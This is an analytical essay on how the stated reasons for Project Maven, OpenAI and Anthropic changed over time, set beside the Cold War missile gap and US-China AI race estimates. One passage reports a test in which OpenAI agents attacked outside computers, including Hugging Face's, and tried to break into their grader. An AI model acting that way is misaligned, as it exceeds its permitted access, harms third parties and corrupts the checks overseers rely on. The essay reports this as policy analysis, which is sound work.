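In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, a small team to apply machine learning to drone video. Its first task was to help the campaign against Islamic State, the armed group that held parts of Iraq and Syria. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the software that grew out of the team's work, and American forces had used it to strike thousands of targets in a war with Iran. As with MIRV, officials began the programme to address an urgent problem but already had a larger purpose in mind, which they kept when the urgent problem faded.

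The companies that build frontier AI also give different reasons for doing so today than when they started. Their executives explain their reasons in public essays, so the changes are easier to follow than those inside the Manhattan Project.

### Drone video and Islamic State

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In his founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the new team to supply algorithms that could detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. The team had to work in 90-day rounds and fit its software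 into existing military systems.

The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its software was soon in use against Islamic State. A 2017 Department of Defense article describes an immediate focus on 38 classes of object that the department needed to recognise, especially in that fight.

In the justification for Project Maven, the condition was that drones used against Islamic State produced more video than analysts could review. The purpose was to get more usable intelligence from the video with less labour, and the claim was that computer vision could do this.

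Work gave a second reason in his opening sentence. He wrote that the Pentagon had to use AI more effectively "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He must have meant other states, since Islamic State was not a serious competitor in machine learning. He also wrote that once the software had succeeded with drone video, the team would move on to other areas of defence intelligence, and he set no end point for the work.

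Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* recounts how details of the company's role spread among the staff and then to the public, and led people to question the reason for the project. The protesters objected to its purpose, since software that finds a truck for an analyst can also find it for a bomber. Rotblat's objection in 1944 was that the condition for the work had lapsed, whereas the fight against Islamic State was still going on when Google's employees protested. As after Rotblat's departure, the work continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as the main industry partner.

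### From labelling video to planning strikes

Project Maven's best-known product today is the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir builds and the military runs. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map. By 2024, American forces in the Middle East were feeding it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS.

When a strike is planned on the system, computer vision models first mark a possible target with a yellow box, and a person checks the label. The user then asks which aircraft or weapons could reach the target, and the software ranks them by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensors. Work's memorandum covered only the first of these steps.

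Targeting seems to have become much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official quoted in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* estimated that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that large language models made it another five times faster. Together, these estimates imply a fiftyfold increase, but both come from one person with an interest in the programme.

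Officials cited much bigger numbers for the war with Iran. They credited Maven with helping to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), more than 2,000 within 96 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed and volume, not how many strikes hit the right target or how many the military could have carried out without Maven.

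Spending and use grew together. The contract ceilings below, from the contract database HigherGov, are the most the Pentagon may spend, so actual spending may be lower.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Founding team | 6 people |
| May 2024 | Ceiling of Palantir's five-year Maven contract | $480 million |
| May 2025 | Ceiling of the same contract after an increase | $1,275 million |
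| May 2025 | Users | more than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | Users | about 50,000 |
| September 2026 | Users | more than 100,000 |
| Fiscal year 2027 | Budget request, shared with a related system, the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |

### The official reasons in 2025 and 2026

When the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling in May 2025, officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected many more military users over the next four years. Demand is a reasonable basis for buying more software licences, but it does not establish what the software is for. It also grows by itself as each command joins a system that the others already use. The Marine Corps had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application when it extended access to every command, including its reserves, in October 2026.

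In March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the fullest statement of purpose when he ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. His memo promised "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg said the decision was needed to keep a "decision advantage" and to make AI the basis of a plan for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. He also said, as CDO Magazine reports, that the system would help American forces "detect, deter, and dominate" their adversaries, although deterrence had not been part of the earlier case for sorting drone video.

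By September Stanley was describing uses in logistics, supply chains, readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He said Maven had already replaced six to ten older systems.

The Islamic State justification has clearly been replaced. The group lost the last of its territory in Syria in March 2019, and the Pentagon stopped presenting it as the reason for Maven. But the shortage of analysts remains, since sensors now collect far more than they did in 2017. Anyone who re-examined that shortage would probably find the software worth having for that reason alone.

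Feinberg's memo repeats Work's broader reason, staying ahead of rivals, almost unchanged. Neither man named a condition that could fail, so the test from the first section cannot go beyond its first question. The claim that Maven delivers this advantage is also hard to check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan for connecting the services and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress.

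The stated reason almost certainly changed between the two memoranda, but it is much less certain that anybody was misled. Work openly wrote that the project would expand, and a defence ministry that finds a useful tool ought to look for other uses for it. The way the most serious expansion happened is harder to defend. Moving from labelling objects to planning attacks on them raises questions about error and responsibility that a shortage of video analysts does not resolve, and every regional command was already using Maven by the time Feinberg made it a permanent programme.

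Path dependence also made the AI model hard to replace. The system's language features ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude from mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wanted to switch, but said that it "wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models", because connecting one to a classified system takes so much work.

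### OpenAI and the fear of a Google monopoly

OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google, which had bought the leading AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if somebody was bound to develop advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it did not mention Google. It argued that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and it presented itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return.

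The condition that a single company would otherwise control the most capable AI no longer holds. In his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto describes the frontier as dominated by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and doubts that the others will catch up. Google remains a strong competitor but has no monopoly.

OpenAI can reasonably take some credit for the absence of a monopoly, which complicates the test. If a counterweight is preventing a monopoly, removing it could bring the danger back, just as a country might disarm after a successful period of deterrence and regret it. This argument supports having several strong developers, but it gives no reason for any one of them to be as large or as fast as possible. It would support a limit on OpenAI as readily as a limit on Google.

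OpenAI has replaced the argument with another. It added a profit-making arm in 2019, turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025, and had filed paperwork for a stock market listing by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The original justification is less certain, because the clearest evidence of a plan to beat Google is a private email, and the public in 2015 would have seen only the more general aim.

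### Compute overhang

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, about the company's route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans. He argued for building AGI soon, partly to avoid a compute overhang, a stock of available computing power that nobody has yet used to train a model. If a developer suddenly used it all, capabilities could jump before anyone had learned to handle them.

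Suppose the computing power a developer can obtain doubles every year. A developer that trains a model at the limit each year doubles the computing power it uses at each step. Another that waits three years and then trains at the limit increases it eightfold in one step. If the larger step is more dangerous, because people have no chance to find problems in intermediate models, then starting early is safer.

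The argument holds only if the supply of computing power grows at about the same rate whatever AI developers do. If their spending speeds up that growth, building early no longer just uses up a stock that would have existed anyway.

That condition looks much weaker now. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI justified the spending by citing American leadership in AI, jobs and economic benefits, and did not mention the overhang that Altman had wanted to avoid.

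OpenAI can fairly reply that a company that buys more chips and immediately trains on them leaves no overhang, which is the gap between the computing power available and the amount in use. This answers part of the objection. But if developers' spending raises the yearly growth in computing power from two times to four, the regular steps double in size, and a three-year wait would end in a jump of 64 times instead of eight. The more a company builds, the more dangerous a later pause becomes by its own reasoning, which gives it a growing argument against ever stopping. A second gap could open if data centres built to answer customers' questions were switched to running AI researchers once models are good enough at research. Steady training does not remove that possibility.

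Altman also wrote in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for training. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, he replied that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He had therefore left open the possibility of changing course, but had not said what evidence would make him do so.

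The overhang argument has been replaced as the public reason for building quickly, though this conclusion deserves only moderate confidence. The argument took up a few lines of one post and may never have had much effect on how fast OpenAI moved. The company also did not announce that it had abandoned the argument, so some of its staff may still believe it.

### Anthropic's place at the frontier

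Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated priority. In March 2023 the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that safety research has to be experimental and that small models are a poor substitute for large ones. The worst problems, it said, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and showing that a large model is dangerous would require studying one. On this reasoning, an organisation that wanted to do this research had to work at the frontier.

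Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models might speed up development of the technology it was meant to make safe. The company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research, and begun releasing it only when other public models had nearly caught up. In 2023, then, Anthropic was claiming that it needed to be close to the frontier and that it had a reason not to push the frontier forward.

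In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every other model. The 2023 argument does not explain why Anthropic took the lead, because a laboratory can study powerful models while staying slightly behind the leader.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason for leading, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that shows responsible practices can succeed puts pressure on others to copy them. He says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, but he concedes that the method still works to some extent from behind and that "being ahead also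 accelerates the field".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession to argue that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He believes Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Whether he is right depends on how much Anthropic's lead speeds up its competitors and how much it improves their safety, and nobody has measured either well. Amodei offers no estimate of the first, and his evidence for the second is an anecdote about hiring.

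Anthropic has also added a national reason, writing in a 2026 paper on AI leadership that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. This argument depends on how close China is, so it belongs with the estimates of China's progress.

The research justification has been renewed with better support than in 2023, because current models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. But Anthropic's own writing shows that the company now justifies its lead mainly with newer reasons. It is less clear whether this change in emphasis amounts to a new purpose, since Amodei says that influencing the rest of the industry was part of the plan from the founding.

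### Amodei's change of mind about slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the extra time would have had no good use. Amodei argued that models could not yet act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria.

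He argues that this has changed because researchers can now learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would work on in that time: better day-to-day operations, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing.

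Amodei names two further changes, which explain why he made the case when he did. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents, working together during a test, attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet.

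Other people have documented some of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. Evidence for the acceleration comes more from the companies. According to Anthropic's figures from the middle of 2026, which Dace relays in *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Code is only one input to research, so these figures support Amodei's claim that there is an acceleration more than his claim about its size. His forecast about the internet is a judgement that no past event can confirm.

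Amodei's account of 2023 is the most doubtful part. Anthropic was then telling the public that it had to work with frontier models because safety research depended on them. If studying those models was as uninformative as studying bacteria would be for a psychologist, the research argument was weak when the company first made it. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic's aim in 2023 was to be at the frontier when models became worth studying. That is a reasonable plan, but *Core Views* made a different argument, that the research was already urgent. Anthropic had also published Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles, in December 2022. It developed the method on the kind of models that Amodei now calls uninformative, and later versions of it are still used to train Claude.

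Much of his case for building AI has not changed. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and to raise economic growth. He still thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He believes developers can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

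Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei treats AI as possibly uncontrollable when discussing safety, and as an obedient instrument of governments when discussing China. If the Hugging Face attack is a sign of what is coming, a national lead may be worth less than Amodei assumes, because a country could build the strongest system first and still fail to control it. Amodei reconsidered how fast to build in light of that attack, and he should have reconsidered the value of a lead too.

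### Self-interest or a change in the facts

Amodei published the essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many readers connected the two. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing manifestos by technology executives, makes the most careful version of this criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He adds that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

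Others are harsher. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and treats the call to slow the frontier as a moat against competitors. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

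Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and chooses to take him at his word, pointing out that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. He also finds the timing "impeccable" because rogue agents had made the danger real to the public, and China was so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Investors had their own reasons to give Amodei the benefit of the doubt. Brad Gerstner, whose firm co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, said that the market knew how to price the risk.

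The timing cannot settle the argument. In 2023 Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI, and a general slowdown would have held it there. In 2026 it was in the lead, and a general slowdown would protect that position. A self-interested executive would therefore have opposed slowing in 2023 and supported it in 2026, but so would an honest one who believed what Amodei says about the models.

Choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage would be better evidence. In September the company promised to take only one step alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this lets others verify what Anthropic does without slowing the company, and that every real slowdown in the plan depended on someone else. That criticism was fair until November, when Anthropic said it had postponed the start of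 training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff from capability work to safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no safety incident had forced the delay.

Six weeks is a real setback for a company in a close race, and it is the best evidence that the change of mind was sincere. But Amodei thought one or two years could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of one year. The share sale went ahead on 19 November. Altman had made a show of postponing OpenAI's own listing, calling it an ill-advised moment to go public, but his company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year.

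Among these cases, Amodei's comes closest to a proper re-examination. He named the old reason for not slowing down, said which facts had changed, and withdrew that reason. That is more than NATO did with its nuclear bombs in 1999 or Altman did with the compute overhang. The justification for building frontier AI at all counts as renewed, but only by his own account of the facts, and it is unclear how much Anthropic's market position influenced that account.

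His promise to stop is the closest he comes to setting an expiry condition, but it depends on what Anthropic believes, and he names no finding there that would change the company's mind. He wrote in September that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, which leaves Anthropic little evidence for judging whether it can build them safely.

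## Threat estimates that are corrected late: the missile gap and the AI race with China

Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on estimates of how far China is behind. Governments have based the size of their nuclear forces on estimates of a rival's strength, and some of those estimates were badly wrong. A government that overestimates its rival builds more than it needs. By the time better intelligence arrives, it has signed contracts and opened factories, and its officials can usually find another reason to keep building. The rival may also have started building in response, which makes the old estimate look right.

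The best-known example is the "missile gap". Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman ICBMs, all of them after it had learned this.

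### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

One explanation for late correction is belief perseverance, the tendency to go on believing something after the evidence for it has collapsed. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it in two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers then told each of them that she had done well or badly, a verdict chosen at random beforehand. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception in full. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, yet those told they had done well still rated their own ability more highly than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions.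 When the researchers also described how first impressions persist, they generally removed participants' false views of themselves.

People seem to hold on to corrected beliefs because they have invented reasons for them. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, those reasons stay in memory after the original claim is retracted and continue to support the belief. An analyst who thinks that Moscow has hundreds of missiles will work out why it wants them, and can still believe that explanation after a new count gives a lower number.

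Later experiments suggest that a good correction works better than the 1975 result implies. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), researchers led people to believe in a made-up event from their own past. Before the researchers admitted this, 52 per cent believed in the event, compared with about 7 per cent immediately afterwards and 8 per cent of those who answered again three days later. In *Debriefing works*, people who had read fake news stories believed them less a week after a detailed correction, even when they still remembered them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a study of 1,092 people, some talked to an AI model that argued for a conspiracy theory. A correction afterwards lowered their belief by 19 points, to below its level before the conversation.

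In all these studies, the correction came from the people who had planted the belief and could say exactly what was false. Intelligence agencies can seldom be so exact. Their corrections arrive in pieces, from secret sources, and other agencies dispute them. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how quickly defence officials will change their minds. During the missile gap, some officials did so within weeks and others resisted for years.

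### Forecasts of the Soviet missile force

The missile gap followed an earlier "bomber gap". Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union built only 93 M-4s, the bomber that had caused much of the alarm, though it also had other types. In the autumn of 1961 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, estimated in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers. By then the United States had 555 B-52s, its largest bomber.

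In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks Soviet rockets had launched the first two artificial satellites. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, reports that by June the agency's analysts were treating this claim as fact. The agency's outside advisers were more careful. They had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by that summer and counted only 15, so they concluded that Moscow was working at a deliberate pace and not in a crash programme.

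The intelligence agencies accepted that conclusion but still expected hundreds of missiles. Parkinson and Potter compare the February 1960 forecast with the numbers that analysts worked out later.

| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
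| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that even the most cautious agencies, the Army and Navy, had expected 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. That was more than twelve times the true number. In early 1960 nobody had identified a single Soviet launch site, but analysts kept forecasting a large force because the Soviet Union kept testing the missile. They did not know that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of this cumbersome first model and speed up work on a smaller one.

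Politics made the forecasts harder to lower. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviets could do to estimating what they intended to do. Senators asked the CIA's director why he had changed the method. The new method was more accurate, but to a suspicious senator it looked like a way of making the problem disappear. The gap became a major issue in that year's presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won.

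McNamara took office in January 1961 and spent his first weeks looking for the missile gap in order to close it. He recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the gap was "exactly the reverse" of what people had believed. He said the United States had about 6,000 long-range warheads, mostly on bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 300. When he told reporters, some Republicans asked, perhaps in jest, for the election to be held again. McNamara thought the Air Force had misread its evidence in good faith.

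The agencies did not revise their formal estimate until September 1961, when they announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The document does not give a figure of exactly four launchers, which comes from later analysis, although its low end allows for a salvo from only "a few launchers". Many accounts attribute the figure to the 1961 estimate, following Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst who advised the Pentagon. The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the revised range as too low and held to about 50 launchers. He expected 250 by mid-1963. The actual number then was 91.

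In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union, along with 80 submarine missiles and 1,720 bombers.

### From closing a gap to a thousand Minutemen

If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the Minuteman programme, the correction should have shrunk it. In November 1961 the United States had 600 Minutemen on order. In his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, reported that McNamara wanted to order 100 more in the next budget and the Air Force 600 more. Taylor noted that McNamara's plan would slow production compared with the previous budget. The correction may have helped to slow the growth of the force, but nobody cancelled the missiles already on order.

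McNamara's long-term plan was for 900 Minutemen in underground silos and 100 on mobile launchers by 1967. He gave Kennedy new reasons for the plan that did not depend on a Soviet lead. He argued that the United States should be able to strike Soviet bomber bases and missile sites after absorbing an attack, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. His list for 1967 had 1,350 to 2,200 targets, up to 1,300 of them ICBM sites, most of which the Soviet Union had not yet built. He also wanted a hedge in case the Soviet force grew faster than expected.

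Part of his memorandum weakens the case for such a large hedge. McNamara was expanding factory capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month, and he expected a new missile to take about 26 months from order to readiness. He was confident that he would notice a large Soviet build-up in time to respond. In the terms of the first section, warning time was longer than rebuild time, which allows a government to order fewer missiles and wait.

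McNamara did use the new facts against the Air Force, which wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles, 300 of them mobile, while he wanted 1,000. His staff calculated how much of the Soviet Union his plan and the services' larger one could each destroy in 1967 after a Soviet first strike. On mid-range assumptions, both would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of the missile silos, compared with 7 per cent for his, but McNamara judged that the gain was not worth $10 billion over five years. He also warned that a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in one blow could provoke an arms race.

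By December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, was applying similar reasoning to McNamara's own plan. The Pentagon's main test was now whether the United States could absorb an attack and still destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 per cent of the population and half of industry. Gordon wrote in the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* that on this test the need for Minutemen beyond the 950 already approved was "questionable", but the Minuteman force still grew to 1,000.

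In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". He also said that more than 2,200 weapons were on alert, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

Planning for the worst made some sense in 1961. When McNamara wrote to Kennedy, he knew roughly how many missiles the Soviets had, but not how many they would build over the next six years. Still, voters had heard that the country was behind and had to catch up, and by the time the American missiles were in their silos, the government was justifying them as a way to stay ahead.

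### Wohlstetter's figures for the 1960s

In the 1970s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that US officials had underestimated Soviet forces in the years after the missile gap, rather than exaggerating them. His *Rivals, But No "Race"* collected 51 forecasts that two defense secretaries had given Congress about Soviet forces whose construction nobody could yet see. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and more than the top in 42. On average, it added at least twice as many missiles as the secretaries had expected.

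In 1964 the agencies expected "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the decade (CIA, *NIE 11-8-64*, 1964). McNamara later raised the forecast for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 to 600–700 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). The Soviet Union eventually had more missiles than the United States.

Wohlstetter also argued that overestimating a threat does not necessarily lead to overbuilding. McNamara declined to build a heavy missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet force to grow and overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences after underestimating how soon it would face Soviet rockets. Wohlstetter also saw no arms race in the spending totals, since American spending on strategic forces had been falling since the mid-1950s.

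His evidence makes the Minuteman force look more prudent, because the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States sooner if the government had stopped at 600 missiles in 1961. His count covers only forecasts made after the missile gap, so it is not evidence about the gap itself. Analysts may even have guessed low in the 1960s because they were embarrassed at having guessed so high in the 1950s, which would mean that agencies correct their last mistake more readily than they measure the present.

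### How a false estimate can make itself true

The low forecasts have another possible explanation. The Soviet Union may have built more because the United States had.

Suppose country A wants as many missiles as it expects country B to have. B plans to build 100, but will not accept less than half of A's total. If A estimates B's plan correctly, both stop at 100. If A wrongly forecasts 400 and builds that many, B raises its target to 200. A's analysts may later discover that B had originally planned only 100, but by then B is building 200, and officials can cite this as proof that the original worry was justified. If B instead insists on matching A's total, it builds 400 and the false forecast comes true.

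International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. What one state does for its own safety makes the other less safe, and the other responds. McNamara, who had told Kennedy that Soviet decisions "will be influenced by our own decisions", publicly called the process an "action-reaction phenomenon" in 1967. His example, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), was that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out.

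American intelligence partly anticipated this. In March 1963 it judged that the Soviet Union was not trying to match American numbers but was "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified records, concludes that both superpowers wanted to avoid inferiority and sought an advantage.

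It remains uncertain how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American programme. Soviet engineers had begun work on the smaller second-generation missile in about 1958, well before the first Minuteman was ready, and American analysts believed throughout that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs. The Soviet Union would probably have built more missiles whatever Washington did, but the American programme gave its leaders a reason to build a larger force sooner.

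### What Americans have said about China since 2017

American warnings about losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what followed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, urged technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions. A national commission on AI said in 2021 that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". In 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

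As early as 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* compared talk of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. The United States and its allies dominated the supply of chips and the most influential AI research at the time. The article also pointed out that software is harder to inspect than missiles, so a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily.

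The warnings grew sharper in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has since said that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that imperfectly follows human intentions.

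In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Amodei, who also thinks that the United States leads. Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas Amodei treats it as the time available for slowing down. Better estimates of the lead would matter a great deal to Amodei's argument but hardly at all to Trump's. Trump's argument applies equally whether China is close or far behind, so no measurement of the lead could show that it no longer holds.

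Chinese state media have drawn equally convenient lessons. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and ordinary internet users in both countries talked about R1, which DeepSeek had trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials took the result as proof that the rules had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhua, the state news agency, took it as proof that the rules had failed and that China was now in the lead. R1 also appeared to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which might have undercut the case for enormous data centres, but American officials argued for building them faster.

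### How far ahead the United States is

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. It wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export rules. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter rules, so its figures need checking against others.

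The length of the lead depends on what one measures.

| What is measured | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match a new kind of model | September 2024 to January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, after four months |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | American models "at least several months ahead", on Anthropic's account |
| Chip production | Forecast for 2026 and 2027 | Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power, then 2 per cent |
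| Everyday engineering work | September 2026 | Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of tasks that the measurement firm Larridin tracks, at about a fifth of the cost |
| Share of the world's computing power | September 2026 | The United States has 74 per cent, according to a White House report |

China is thus a few months behind in model quality, far behind in chips, and possibly ahead on price. People can argue that the race is close or that the American lead is safe, depending on whether they cite the models or the chips. Kumari reports that American models still lead on the most complex tasks, which matter most for military power or for automating research.

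Copying further complicates the comparison. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training on the output. If much of China's progress comes from copying, its laboratories can follow closely but not overtake, because once in front they would have nothing to copy.

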